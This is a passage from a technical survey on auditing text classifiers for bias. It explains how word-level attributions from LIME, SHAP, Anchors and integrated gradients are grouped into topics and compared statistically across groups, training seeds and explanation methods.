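To validate the result, Fast and colleagues counted category words in 3,500 documents with both lexicons. The counts had an average correlation of 0.906 across 12 shared categories, with 0.935 for sex and 0.901 for death. They did not compare family or violence. They also chose seeds to match LIWC's categories as closely as possible, so an auditor who invents a new category can expect somewhat less agreement. The choice of seeds can greatly affect a category. When the researchers removed "kill" from the seeds for death, the category lost words such as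 "murder" and "execute", and its correlation with LIWC fell to 0.82.

High correlations between counts are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they depend mostly on common words, whereas a topic weight can depend on a few less common words with large attributions. And both lexicons could be wrong about the same word. For example, Empath's violence category includes "break" and "broken", so a complaint about a broken dishwasher adds to the weight of violence. Every fixed list has this problem because it assigns a word to the same categories in every context.

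Lin and Morency had six people rate how strongly each of 100 sentences from the television series *Friends* expressed each of LIWC's 52 topics. They compared the ratings with LIWC's word counts, which ignore context, and with scores from their own method, which embeds the whole sentence and measures its similarity to the average embedding of each category's words. The sentence scores agreed with the human ratings significantly better. Extending LIWC's lists with similar words made no significant difference, so missing context was probably a bigger problem than missing vocabulary. But after the researchers fine-tuned the embedding model on dialogue from the series, its scores agreed with the human ratings less well than word counts did. Another drawback for an audit is that the method scores whole sentences, while attributions belong to individual words.

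Auditors can also group words by their embeddings, without a list. Jalali and colleagues did this to look for gender bias in a classifier that detects complaints in Yelp reviews. For each word, they calculated its average similarity to six male words, such as "man" and "sir", and to six female words, such as "woman" and "madam". They treated a difference of more than 0.1 as a sign of gender. By this measure, "architect" (0.226) and "thief" (0.123) were male, and "nurse" (−0.213) was female.

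These groupings reproduce stereotypes in the text the embeddings were learned from. That may help in a search for proxies, but it makes some conclusions circular. If an auditor uses embeddings to define a "female" topic and finds that it contains caring professions, the finding is about the embeddings, not the classifier. Ambiguous words also remain a problem, because this older type of embedding gives "shoot" a single position for photography, basketball and gunfire.

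Topic models can partly separate a word's different meanings. The most common one, latent Dirichlet allocation, treats each document as a mixture of topics and assigns every occurrence of a word to one of them, based partly on the other words in the document. "Shoot" can therefore count towards one topic in a fashion article and another in a crime report. The auditor has to name the topics afterwards, and some have no obvious name, like the masculine topic that Devinney and colleagues found in English news. Jalali and colleagues instead suggest using the technique to sort whole messages into segments and then comparing the most influential words in each.

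A large language model can read the sentence around each word before labelling it, so in principle it should handle ambiguity best. Andrushko, Schmitt and Solopova (2026), in *UkrMeme*, used GPT-4o to sort the most influential words in Ukrainian war memes into five categories: named entities, emotional language, rhetoric, neutral content and other. GPT-4o's labels matched human labels for 80.3% of 61 words. With so few words, the true agreement rate could plausibly be between about 69% and 88%. The categories are also broader than topics such as "family" or "violence", which may be easier to recognise, so an auditor would need to check a labelled sample for each new set of topics.

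Whatever the method, some influential words will belong to no topic. Jalali and colleagues matched the top complaint words against a lexicon of positive and negative words, but the lexicon lacked "tasteless", "undercooked" and "soggy", which were among the strongest signs of a bad restaurant review. It is therefore useful to calculate what share of the total absolute attribution falls on unassigned words. If the share is 80%, even a large difference between topics describes only a small part of the model's behaviour.

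Some words belong to several topics. Empath lists "hurt" under both violence and pain, for example. An auditor who wants to read each topic separately can count the word's full attribution in both, but the topic weights then add up to more than the total for the text. Splitting the attribution between the topics avoids this, but makes each topic's weight depend on which other topics are in the lexicon.

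### Combining the attributions

Suppose the words of topic *T* occur *n* times in all the texts together, with attributions *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ. The three most common topic weights are the signed sum, the mean per occurrence and the mean absolute weight:

$$\text{Sum}_T=\sum_{j=1}^{n}a_j,\qquad \text{Mean}_T=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}a_j,\qquad \text{Abs}_T=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|a_j|$$

Different ways of adding up word weights can rank the same topics in three different orders. In an invented example, a classifier predicts a speaker's gender, and a positive attribution pushes the prediction towards "female". Family words occur 40 times, each with an attribution of +0.05. Violent words occur 10 times, each with −0.12. Sexual words occur 8 times, four with +0.20 and four with −0.15.

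| Topic | Occurrences | Signed sum | Mean per occurrence | Mean absolute weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 40 | **+2.00** | +0.05 | 0.05 |
| Violence | 10 | −1.20 | **−0.12** | 0.12 |
| Sex | 8 | +0.20 | +0.025 | **0.175** |

The topics rank family, violence, sex by the size of the sum; violence, family, sex by the size of the signed mean; and sex, violence, family by the mean absolute weight.

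The sum measures how far a topic moved the predictions in total across this collection of texts. Family comes first because its words are common, although each has a small effect. The sum suits an auditor who wants to know what drove the classifier's decisions on a typical month of posts, but it would change if people wrote about their families less often. The signed mean estimates how far, and in which direction, a word from the topic pushes the prediction when it occurs. This is closer to what people usually mean by a learned association. For example, the weight of violence would stay the same if violent words became twice as common but kept the same attributions.

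The mean absolute weight measures how strongly the classifier reacts to the topic in either direction. In the example, only this measure shows that sexual words have the largest effects, because their positive and negative attributions nearly cancel in the other two. They may cancel because the topic mixes words that the model associates with women and words that it associates with men, or because the same word has opposite effects in different sentences. The auditor has to look at the individual words to find out which. In the first case, splitting the topic in two would solve the problem.

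Because absolute weights cannot be negative, random errors in the attributions do not cancel out as they do in a signed mean. If a topic had no effect but LIME's sampling noise gave its words attributions of +0.05 and −0.05 equally often, the signed mean would be zero, but the mean absolute weight would be 0.05, as high as for the family topic. One precaution is to calculate the mean absolute weight of words that should not matter, such as "of" and "the", and use it as a floor.

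*TopEx* (2023), a method for comparing models by topic, starts from absolute Shapley values. It gives each word *w* a global score

$$g_w=C(w)\sum_{j}|a_j|$$

where the sum covers all occurrences of the word. With *C*(*w*) = 1, this is the traditional total. For the three topics above, the totals would be 2.00 for family, 1.40 for sex and 1.20 for violence, which is yet another order. The alternative is a factor that removes the influence of word frequency, and the method's published results use that version.

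A mean can also weight either each occurrence or each word equally. Suppose "mother" supplies 36 of a topic's 40 occurrences, at +0.06 each, and "cousin" supplies the other four, at −0.04 each. The mean over occurrences is +0.05, but the mean of the two words' averages is only +0.01. The mean over occurrences mostly reflects "mother". The mean over words summarizes the whole topic better, but it depends heavily on the four occurrences of "cousin". A single long text full of family words can likewise dominate a mean over occurrences. Averaging within each text first prevents this.

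### Published ways of building global explanations

The methods in this part rank words across a whole dataset, and the auditor can then sort the ranked words by topic. Ribeiro and colleagues included such a score in their original work on LIME. If *W*ᵢⱼ is the absolute LIME weight of word *j* in text *i*, the word's global importance is

$$I_j=\sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$$

SP-LIME uses these scores to select a few texts whose explanations together cover as many important words as possible. Taking the square root of each word's summed weight does not change the order of individual words, but it does affect topic totals. One word with a summed weight of 100 contributes 10, while four words with 25 each together contribute 20. A topic with a varied vocabulary therefore gets a higher weight than a topic that depends on one common word, even if the attributions add up to the same amount.

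NormLIME produces a separate ranking for each class. *MeLIME* (Botari, Hvilshøj and colleagues, 2020) describes it as aggregating and normalising many local explanations. In a user study in *NormLime* (Ahern, Noack and colleagues, 2019), people strongly preferred NormLIME's class-specific explanations to other measures of importance. For a gender classifier, separate rankings for "female" and "male" also avoid the cancellation in the example above, because a word that pushes in both directions can appear in both rankings.

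The most detailed comparison of global scores uses Anchors, a method related to LIME. A word is an anchor if the model usually keeps its prediction when software replaces other words at random but leaves that word in place. This gives a yes-or-no answer for each occurrence instead of a weight. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, looked for the best way to combine these answers over thousands of texts. For each word *w* and class, let *A*⁺ be the number of times the word is an anchor and *A*⁻ the number of times it is not. Two existing scores are the square root of *A*⁺ and the average

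$$G_{\text{av}}(w)=\frac{A^+(w)}{A^+(w)+A^-(w)}$$

The square root overrates common words like "the", which are so frequent that they become anchors by chance fairly often. The average overrates rare words instead, giving the highest possible score to a word that occurs once and happens to be an anchor. A third score lowers the square-root score of words that are anchors for several classes, but this helped little because most words were anchors for at most one class.

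Mor and colleagues propose a probabilistic model instead. It assumes that a given share of anchors, α, are genuine and that the rest are ordinary words that the algorithm marked by mistake. The estimated probability that a genuine anchor is the word *w* is then

$$\tilde q(w)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{A^+(w)}{\sum_{w'}A^+(w')}-\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}-1\right)\frac{A^-(w)}{\sum_{w'}A^-(w')}$$

They set α to 0.5, which reduces the formula to twice the word's share of all anchors minus its share of all other words. The invented figures below, for a dataset with 1,000 anchors and 100,000 other words, show how the scores differ.

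| Word | Times an anchor | Other occurrences | Square root | Average | Probabilistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 50 | 8,000 | **7.1** | 0.6% | 0.020 |
| "broke" | 30 | 100 | 5.5 | 23% | **0.059** |
| "lavender" | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | **100%** | 0.002 |

The researchers tested the scores on tweets and Amazon reviews by removing the 20 top-ranked words one after another and measuring how far the probability of the class fell. The probabilistic score clearly beat the average, but the square root did about as well as the probabilistic score. The researchers still prefer the probabilistic score because its word lists are more useful to read. For one class of toy reviews, the square root's top ten included "it", "the", "to", "this" and "was", and the average's included "mouths" and "tone".

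Applying Anchors directly to 10,000 documents took almost two days, and still took more than an hour after the code was improved. Mor and colleagues stop testing words that can no longer reach the top 20, and they accept less certainty about each anchor because errors tend to average out over many texts. Together, their changes made the computation up to 30 times faster. The faster versions generally found about 80% of the same top words and lost a little quality in most cases.

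They also checked whether the top words influenced the classifier. When they added the sentence "It is just a small item" to toy reviews of the opposite class, the classifier's accuracy fell by 60%. With "usual" in place of "small", it fell by 8%. An auditor could do the same with a topic's top words to test the topic weight without relying on any attribution method.

### Content words and common words

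Many words that a classifier uses have no topic in the ordinary sense. In *Class Explanations*, Saynova, Bruinsma and colleagues (2023) trained a BERT model to tell whether a speech in the Swedish parliament came from the Social Democrats or the conservative Moderates. The model was right about 78% of the time, while two people who tried the task on 100 speeches scored 58% and 56%. The researchers suspect that the people looked for clues about policy, and that the model also picked up small differences in how often the parties use ordinary words such as "also".

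To separate the two kinds of evidence, they took the ten words with the largest LIME weights in each correctly classified speech and sorted them by party according to their sign. They then calculated a relevance score for each word *j*,

$$h_j=\frac{1}{m_j}\sum_{i=1}^{N}W_{ij}$$

where *W*ᵢⱼ is now the signed LIME weight, *N* is the number of speeches and *m*ⱼ is the number of times the word occurs in them. Every occurrence counts in the denominator, even if the word missed the top ten in that speech, so common words that only sometimes matter end up near the bottom. For the Moderates, the highest-ranked terms included the Swedish words for "left-wing government" and "benefits dependency", and the lowest were "as" and two forms of "one".

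A second ranking used the LIME weights only in the first step. The researchers then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the embeddings of the selected words varied most. Political terms such as "expenditure area" lay at one end and general words such as "beautiful" at the other. The model was right on 88% of the speeches whose explanations leaned towards the political end and 79% of the rest. This suggests that political terms were more reliable evidence, though only 211 of the 2,000 speeches were in the first group.

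A bias audit should not discard common words altogether. A gender classifier may depend on how often a speaker says "also", and an audit limited to the topics of family, violence and sex would miss this. Standard lists of common words also tend to include "she", "her" and "him", so filtering with such a list, as many text-processing tools do by default, removes the most direct gender cues from the results while the model continues to use them. It is safer to put the common words in their own topic and the pronouns in another.

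### Treating a topic as one unit

The auditor can measure the effect of a whole topic at once instead of adding up word weights. The simplest way is to mask all of the topic's words together, which is a form of occlusion. The result can be very different from the sum of the single-word effects.

Suppose an abuse detector raises its score by 0.60 if a text contains "woman" and at least one violent word, and it scores a text containing "woman", "attacked" and "stabbed". As with the two insults in the earlier example, masking either violent word alone changes nothing, so their occlusion weights add up to zero, even though masking both lowers the score by 0.60.

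Shapley values divide the credit more evenly, but they too depend on whether the players are words or topics. With three words as players, "woman" gets 0.40 and the two violent words get 0.10 each, so violence gets a total of 0.20. If the violent words are instead a single player, always added or removed together, that player and "woman" get 0.30 each.

| Method | Violence as a sum of two words | Violence as one unit |
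|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 0.60 |
| Shapley values | 0.20 | 0.30 |

With Owen values, also from game theory, the auditor can treat the topic as one player and still get a weight for each word. The auditor again adds words to the empty text, but only uses every order that keeps each topic's words next to one another. In the example, "attacked" and "stabbed" get 0.15 each. The Owen values of a topic's words always add up to the topic's Shapley value as a single player.

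For Shapley values, adding up the word values often gives the same answer as treating the topic as one player. Interactions within a topic make no difference, because the topic receives all of the credit either way. Interactions between two words from different topics also make no difference, because each topic gets half. The results can differ only when three or more words from at least two topics interact, as they do here. With occlusion, even two insults in the same text are enough to make the results differ.

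Grouping also saves computation. If a text's words belong to five topics, there are only 32 subsets of topics, so the auditor can calculate the Shapley values exactly. But removing every family word from a story about a family leaves a very unnatural text, so the change in the model's output may reflect the gaps as much as the missing topic.

Integrated Directional Gradients extend integrated gradients to groups of words. Ballestero Ribó (2025), in *Explaining Word Interactions Using Integrated Directional Gradients*, sets out the method and applies it to a hate speech detector. For a group *S*, let *z*ˢ be the part of the step from the baseline *x*′ to the real input *x* that belongs to the group's words, with zeros for all other words. The method calculates the slope of the score in this direction along the whole path, converts it into a share called the dividend, and adds up the dividends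 of the group and of all the smaller groups inside it:

$$\text{IDG}(S)=\int_0^1\nabla f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\cdot\frac{z^S}{\lVert z^S\rVert}\,d\alpha$$

$$d(S)=\frac{|\text{IDG}(S)|}{\sum_{T\in M}|\text{IDG}(T)|},\qquad v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S,\;T\in M}d(T)$$

*M* is the list of groups the user considers meaningful. Ballestero Ribó uses the phrases in a sentence's grammatical structure, such as "bright cheerful colors". A topic's words are usually scattered through the text, so an auditor would have to add them to the list as an extra group. The values cannot be negative, so Ballestero Ribó attaches the sign of IDG(*S*) afterwards to restore the direction. In the tests, single-word weights were less faithful than those from SHAP and ordinary integrated gradients, but phrase weights scored well.

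A group's value is never lower than the combined values of separate groups inside it, and there can be a surplus even when the words do not interact. IDG(*S*) is the sum of the words' ordinary integrated gradients divided by the length of *z*ˢ. Take a model that adds up the effects of two words, with integrated gradients of 0.3 and 0.4 and steps of length 1. The pair has an IDG of 0.7/√2, or about 0.49. After normalisation, the two words have values of 0.25 and 0.33, while the pair has a value of 1, a surplus of about 0.41 without any interaction. An auditor who wants to measure interactions should compare masking the words together with masking them separately.

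### Rare words, names and topic size

A word that occurs once or twice can get an extreme average by chance, so most studies set a minimum frequency. Mor and colleagues left out words with fewer than five occurrences, and Saynova and colleagues required a word to appear in at least three speeches. Because it counts texts, the second rule can exclude a word that the first would keep, such as a character's name that occurs 40 times in a single play.

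Jalali and colleagues set the threshold at 0.01% of the number of reviews so that it would adapt to datasets of different sizes. For their 10,000 hotel reviews, the threshold is one occurrence, which excludes no words. This may help explain why the first names "tina" and "natalie" appeared among the influential words when the researchers trained a separate model for each type of business.

Requiring a minimum number of occurrences for each word can weaken a topic audit, because a topic is meant to pool evidence from many rare words. If the eight occurrences of sexual words in the earlier example were eight different words, a minimum of five occurrences per word would remove the whole topic. It makes more sense to set a minimum number of occurrences and texts for the topic, and to check that no single word supplies most of the topic's weight.

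Names need different treatment in the two kinds of audit. In a group-prediction audit, it makes sense to mask them, as Keith and colleagues did with Calderón's characters. Saynova and colleagues masked references to politicians and parties before training. Masking is rarely complete. In their study, the Swedish abbreviation for the Christian Democrats and a word meaning "Moderate-led" still reached the top five for the Social Democrats.

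In a task audit, the model already exists, so masking names in the audit texts would only hide its reliance on them. A complaint detector's response to "tina" is itself a possible bias, so the auditor should keep the names and give them their own topic, perhaps divided into women's and men's names.

A topic can also get a large weight simply because it contains many words. In *Listening for Alzheimer's clues*, Blazquez-Folch, Calm and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem with models that detect cognitive impairment from recorded speech. They grouped the models' inputs into domains such as vocabulary, grammar and sound, and divided each domain's total SHAP importance by its number of features. Otherwise, a domain with many weak features could outrank one with a few strong features.

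It is less obvious what to divide by for words. Dividing by the number of occurrences gives the mean from the worked example. The length of the word list is a poor substitute, because a thorough list with many words that never occur in the texts lowers the topic's weight. Suppose the family list has 200 entries and the violence list has 20. Dividing the signed sums by these lengths gives +0.01 and −0.06, a sixfold difference in size, whereas the means per occurrence differ by a factor of 2.4. Adding 200 obscure terms for relatives would halve the family weight without any change in the model or the texts.

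## How topic weights are compared across groups, models and explanation methods

A topic weight is an estimate from a limited set of texts. Suppose family words have a mean attribution of +0.05 in texts by women and +0.03 in texts by men. The gap may reflect a difference in how the classifier treats the two groups, or just a few unusual texts. To find out, the auditor measures how much the gap changes when the set of texts changes.

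### Why the unit is the document

In the prose fiction of the British National Corpus, male authors use the name "Matilda" 408 times and female authors 169 times. *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora* (Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues, 2016) tested this difference with several methods. The chi-squared test, which treats every word as an independent draw, gave a p-value below 0.0001. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups do not really differ. But all 408 uses by men come from a single text, and only five of the 409 texts contain the name. Three tests that count each text as one observation gave p-values of 0.19, 0.44 and 0.78, so the difference could easily be chance.

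Words cluster within a text because the text has a subject. Mildenberger (2023) points out in *Assessing keyness using permutation tests* that topic modelling assumes this clustering, while researchers who compare word frequencies in the same corpora routinely ignore it.

Attributions have an additional reason to cluster. The weights of "mother" and "cousin" in one text depend on the same surrounding words and the same prediction, so they tend to rise and fall together. If each text contains *m* topic words whose attributions have a correlation of ρ, then *n* occurrences carry only as much information about the mean as

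$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 400 family words spread evenly over 20 texts and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is about 60.

Sometimes even the document is too small a sampling unit. Characters in one Calderón play share a plot, so an auditor of that model should treat the 109 plays as the sample, not the 1,515 characters. Similarly, several comments by one user should count as one unit.

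### Intervals and permutation tests

A bootstrap interval shows how much a result depends on the particular texts in the sample. Suppose there are 200 texts by women and 300 by men. The auditor randomly draws 200 texts from the women's and 300 from the men's, with replacement, so some texts appear more than once and others not at all. Each text is drawn whole, with all its words. The auditor then recalculates the two topic weights and the difference between them, and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval. If it runs from +0.01 to +0.03, family words probably do push the classifier harder towards "female" in texts by women. If it includes zero, the auditor can't tell from these texts which group has the larger weight.

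A permutation test instead estimates how often chance alone would produce such a gap. In an invented example with eight texts, the family weights are 0.08, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.01 for the women, and 0.03, 0.02, 0.00 and −0.01 for the men. The means differ by 0.04. There are 70 ways to divide the eight texts into two groups of four, and six of them give a difference of at least 0.04 in either direction, so the p-value is 6/70, or 0.09. With so few texts, even perfectly separated groups would only give a p-value of 2/70, or 0.03.

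With more texts, the auditor shuffles the group labels at random instead of listing every division. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025), an audit of image generators, shuffled the labels 10,000 times for each of 360 combinations of model, object and social group. Naming the group changed the pictured objects significantly at the 0.01 level in 269 combinations, compared with about four expected by chance.

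Ordinary statistical tests also work if the auditor uses one value per text. *CLE-SH* (2024), a software package for analysing SHAP values, uses a t-test to compare the means of two groups, a rank-based test if the values are far from normally distributed, and analysis of variance for more than two groups. Lijffijt and colleagues recommend the t-test, the rank-based test or the bootstrap. All of these assume that the texts are a random sample from a larger population. Koplenig, in *A non-parametric significance test to compare corpora*, objects that corpora do not meet this assumption. A narrow confidence interval from one month of posts on one website therefore does not show that the result holds for other websites.

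A non-significant difference does not prove that two groups are alike. Blazquez-Folch and colleagues compared the SHAP weights of their speech features between men and women and found no significant difference in any domain. Yet in their model for separating mild impairment from Alzheimer's dementia, women were 75% of the misclassified people but only 65% of the dataset. An interval around each difference in weights would have shown how large a gap was still possible.

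### Testing many topics

If an auditor tests each of Empath's 194 categories at the 0.05 level, about ten will look significant even if the groups do not differ at all. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it to 0.00026 for Empath. The auditor then needs enough random samples to reach that threshold, because *N* samples cannot give a p-value below 1/(1 + *N*), according to the instructions for *Bootstrap Test*, a program for comparing corpora. With only 1,000 samples, no category could be significant.

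Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false finding, which is strict for an audit meant to find candidates for further examination. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false findings among the reported topics. The auditor sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th value is at most 0.05 × *k*/*m*, and reports the first *k* topics. With five topics and p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.028, 0.20 and 0.60, Bonferroni keeps one topic and Benjamini–Hochberg keeps three.

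Another option is to cover all the topics with a single test. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes an "Equal Treatment Inspector", a second classifier that predicts a person's group from the model's attributions alone. If it does better than chance on new cases, the attributions differ between the groups. With text, however, the inspector can also succeed because the groups write about different things, since a word that does not occur gets no attribution.

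### Comparing rankings

Auditors often want to compare whole rankings, such as those of the most influential words in two models. *Pattern-Based Graph Classification* (2025) notes two drawbacks of Kendall's tau, a common measure of rank agreement: it requires both lists to contain the same items, and it gives a disagreement at rank 500 as much weight as one at the top.

Rank-biased overlap avoids both problems. For each depth *d*, let *A*_d be the share of items that the top *d* of both lists have in common. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (2024) gives the definition as

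$$\text{RBO}=\frac{1-p}{p}\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}A_d\,p^{d}$$

The result is 0 for lists with nothing in common and 1 for identical lists. The auditor chooses *p*, a number between 0 and 1. *Assessing Efficiency-Effectiveness Tradeoffs in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems Without Using Relevance Judgments* (2015) interprets *p* as the chance that a reader who has looked at one rank goes on to the next. When *p* is 0.9, the reader looks at ten ranks on average.

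The choice of *p* can decide whether two rankings appear to agree, especially when the lists are short. In the earlier example with three topics, the signed sum ranked them family, violence, sex, and the mean absolute weight ranked them in the opposite order. The top items differ, the top two share one item, and from the third rank on the lists contain the same topics, so the proportion shared at each depth is 0, 1/2 and then 1. The rank-biased overlap is 0.38 with *p* = 0.5 but 0.86 with *p* = 0.9, which looks like strong agreement even though the order is reversed. Rank-biased overlap therefore suits long word lists better than a handful of topics.

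Honig (2024), in *On frogs and swings*, used rank-biased overlap to compare two word rankings for a Dutch BERT model that predicts whether a girl or a boy told a story. Both rankings combined the same attributions, but one used the plain average and the other gave more weight to words that occur in few stories. Their overlap was only 0.35 for girls' words and 0.47 for boys' words, at *p* = 0.991. The top word for girls in the second ranking was "swing", which occurs seven times in the whole dataset, in three stories. When Honig added 379 stories by children whose gender was unknown, "swing" fell from first place to 25th. The original test set had only 24 stories, so a word from one or two of them could easily reach the top.

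Ties also create false precision. Honig found that ranking words by simple counts produced long runs of words with the same count, whose order meant nothing. Topics with a weight of zero cause the same problem.

### Comparing weights from different models

Raw topic weights can differ between classifiers that make identical decisions. If an auditor doubles a classifier's log-odds, a probability of 0.73 becomes 0.88, but every comment stays on the same side of the 50% threshold. Every Shapley value in log-odds also doubles, so someone comparing the raw topic weights would conclude that the second version relies twice as heavily on family words. Real models also differ in confidence, and some report probabilities while others report raw scores.

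A common solution is to turn the attributions into shares. *Outraged AI* (2025), a study of how language models respond to unfairness, had trained separate classifiers for different sample groups and needed to compare their SHAP values. It divided each attribution by the sum of the absolute attributions in the same case:

$$\hat\phi_{i,j}=\frac{\phi_{i,j}}{\sum_{k}|\phi_{i,k}|}$$

Here *i* is the case and *j* is the feature. Attributions of 0.20, −0.10 and 0.10 become 0.50, −0.25 and 0.25, keeping their signs. Doubling the original values would give the same results.

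Normalising removes differences in scale, but it also removes the overall strength of the attributions. Attributions of 0.002, −0.001 and 0.001 become 0.50, −0.25 and 0.25, although no word in that text matters much. Shares also depend on one another. If a model gives family words 0.10 out of a total of 0.40, their share is 25%. If a second model gives them the same 0.10 but adds 0.40 for pronouns, their share falls to 12.5%, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that the second model relies less on family words. It is safer to report both the raw weights and the shares, and to use the same explanation method, baseline and output scale for both models.

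### Retraining with another random seed

A number called the random seed controls the random choices made during training. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2023) trained the French language model CamemBERT 200 times to separate news articles from opinion pieces. The runs differed only in the seed, which set the starting values of the final layers, the order of the training texts and which connections were temporarily switched off during training. The 100 most accurate models had accuracies between 95.4% and 96.6%, differences small enough to be due to chance.

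The models' explanations differed much more. Bogaert and colleagues computed them with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction back through the network and divides it among the words. They then correlated different models' explanations of two short news texts that the models classified the same way. The correlation would be 1 for identical explanations and 0 for random ones. It was 0.15 for one text and 0.42 for the other, with bootstrap intervals of 0.07 to 0.23 and 0.35 to 0.49.

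Topic weights may be more stable than the weights of individual words, since differences for individual words can average out over many texts. However, the models sometimes emphasised different kinds of words. On one article, two of the models emphasised punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks, while a third emphasised nouns such as "parties" and "government". An audit by topic would have counted politics as important in only one of the three. The experiment covers only two texts and one explanation method, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. A simpler model with 19 hand-made features gave the same explanation every time, but its accuracy was only 88.9%.

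An audit of a deployed abuse detector concerns that one model, so it doesn't matter what models other random seeds might have produced. A group-prediction audit usually makes a claim about how men and women write or how an author depicts them, and that claim has little support if a new seed changes the topic weights. Honig kept the best of ten models, which was right on 79% of its 24 test stories, compared with an average of 63%, and part of that difference was probably luck.

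Seeds also help show whether a change in training caused a change in the explanations. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) compares a legal text classifier trained with and without a penalty meant to reduce stereotypes, using the same five seeds for both. With all five seeds, the penalty made the words that SHAP ranked highest less able to reproduce the prediction on their own. Gaps between demographic groups did not shrink, so two models can evidently differ in their explanations without differing in fairness. A control penalty built from shuffled word pairs had the same effect on the explanations, so the stereotype content of the penalty was not the cause.

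### Agreement between explanation methods

If LIME and SHAP give a topic different weights in the same model, at least one of them is a poor guide for the audit. Jeyaraj and Delany (2025), in *Detecting Gender Stereotypical Language using Model-agnostic and Model-specific Explanations*, compared LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and attention on a BERT model that detects gender stereotypes in short texts. Three people per text marked the words that suggested a stereotype to them. For each method, Jeyaraj and Delany chose a threshold above which a word counted as influential, and measured the overlap between two sets of words with the Jaccard index:

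$$J(S_1,S_2)=\frac{|S_1\cap S_2|}{|S_1\cup S_2|}$$

| | Overlap with words marked by at least two people |
|---|---|
| LIME | 32.4% |
| SHAP | 37.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 36.5% |
| Attention | 37.9% |

On the texts where all three people agreed on some words, the overlap with those words was even lower, between 12% and 26%. The best combination of methods reached 38.2%, barely better than attention alone. The overlap ranged from 44% for LIME to 65% for SHAP on hate speech, where slurs and words like "kill" are easy to spot, but never exceeded 12% on film reviews.

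These figures measure whether an explanation looks sensible to people, not whether it is faithful to the model. If a model relies on an irrelevant word, a faithful explanation should highlight that word, and its overlap with people's choices will fall. People did not agree closely with one another either. Jeyaraj and Delany also report that the methods rarely picked out "he", "she" or "her", but they had filtered out common words beforehand, which usually removes these pronouns.

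The words selected by the methods overlapped with one another far more than with the words people selected. SHAP, integrated gradients and attention overlapped by 93% to 96%, and LIME overlapped with each of them by 65% to 67%. Some of this overlap may come from the thresholds. LIME selected fewer words per text than the other three, and people selected the fewest. If a text has ten content words and two methods each select nine, their selections must overlap by at least 80%, even if the methods rank the words in opposite orders.

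Measuring the overlap between sets of influential words also ignores how weight is spread among the words, which affects topic weights. Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied SHAP and integrated gradients to a RoBERTa model that detects toxic comments. SHAP concentrated the weight on a few explicit words, while integrated gradients spread it over more of the text. In one harmless comment, the words with the largest integrated gradients included "away", "war" and "to". If this pattern holds generally, SHAP will give higher topic weights to insults and integrated gradients will give higher topic weights to common words, even where both methods mark the same words as influential.

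The evidence for that pattern is weak. Dhara and Sheth compared selected examples and did not calculate an agreement score. Their model classified 94% of the test comments correctly, but labeling every comment "non-toxic" would have been correct for 92%, and the model missed 120 of the 316 toxic comments. An auditor who finds that two methods disagree about a topic can mask the topic's words and check how much the predictions change.

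### An aggregate bias score for language models

In *How Can You Tell if Your Large Language Model Could Be a Closet Antisemite?*, Dutta, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) combine attributions into a single score per model, which makes models easy to rank. Their probes are hostile sentences with the group's name masked. For each probe, they calculate how much the descriptive words raise the model's probability of filling the mask with each group on a list. The model doesn't have to write anything, so the method also works on models that refuse to complete such sentences.

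Let φⱼ(*g*) be the Shapley value of descriptive word *j* for group *g*, and *D* the set of descriptive words. The method averages the values over the words and uses a softmax to turn the averages into shares that add up to 1:

$$a_x(g)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{j\in D}\phi_j(g),\qquad \alpha_x(g)=\frac{e^{a_x(g)}}{\sum_{g'}e^{a_x(g')}}$$

If three groups have averages of 0.30, 0 and −0.10, their shares are 0.41, 0.31 and 0.28. The aggregate bias score *B*(*g*) is the group's mean share over all probes. A model that favoured no group would give each of the *n* groups a score of 1/*n*, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the distance from that uniform distribution:

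$$\text{KL}=\sum_{g}B(g)\log\frac{B(g)}{1/n}$$

For the three shares above, it is 0.015. The highest possible value for three groups is log 3, or 1.10.

Dutta and colleagues audited five open models from 2023 and 2024, which are now several generations old. They used two sets of probes, 100 with a list of 10 groups and 900 with a list of 20. The models ranked in the same order on both sets, with Llama 3 showing the lowest divergence. The divergences on the two sets correlated at 0.90, but with only five models, a 95% interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.99. Jews were among the three highest-scoring groups in four of the five models. Gemma 2 had markedly higher scores for Jews and Muslims than its predecessor, Gemma.

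Shapley values can be negative, because a word can make a group less likely, although the paper states that they lie between 0 and 1. If the model divides its probability among the listed groups only, the probabilities add up to 1 with or without the word, so a word that raises the probability of one group must lower that of at least one other. The mistake does not invalidate the later steps, because a softmax also turns negative numbers into positive shares.

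The averaging step makes the Shapley values unnecessary. They add up to the full change in probability, so *a*ₓ(*g*) is that change divided by the number of descriptive words. Two runs of the model per probe would be enough to compute the score, and it doesn't show which words matter.

The softmax also compresses the scores. A probability can rise by at most 1, so with ten groups and one descriptive word, no group's share can exceed about 0.25. With five descriptive words, the limit is about 0.12, barely above the uniform share of 0.10. Sentences with more descriptive words therefore make a model look less biased.

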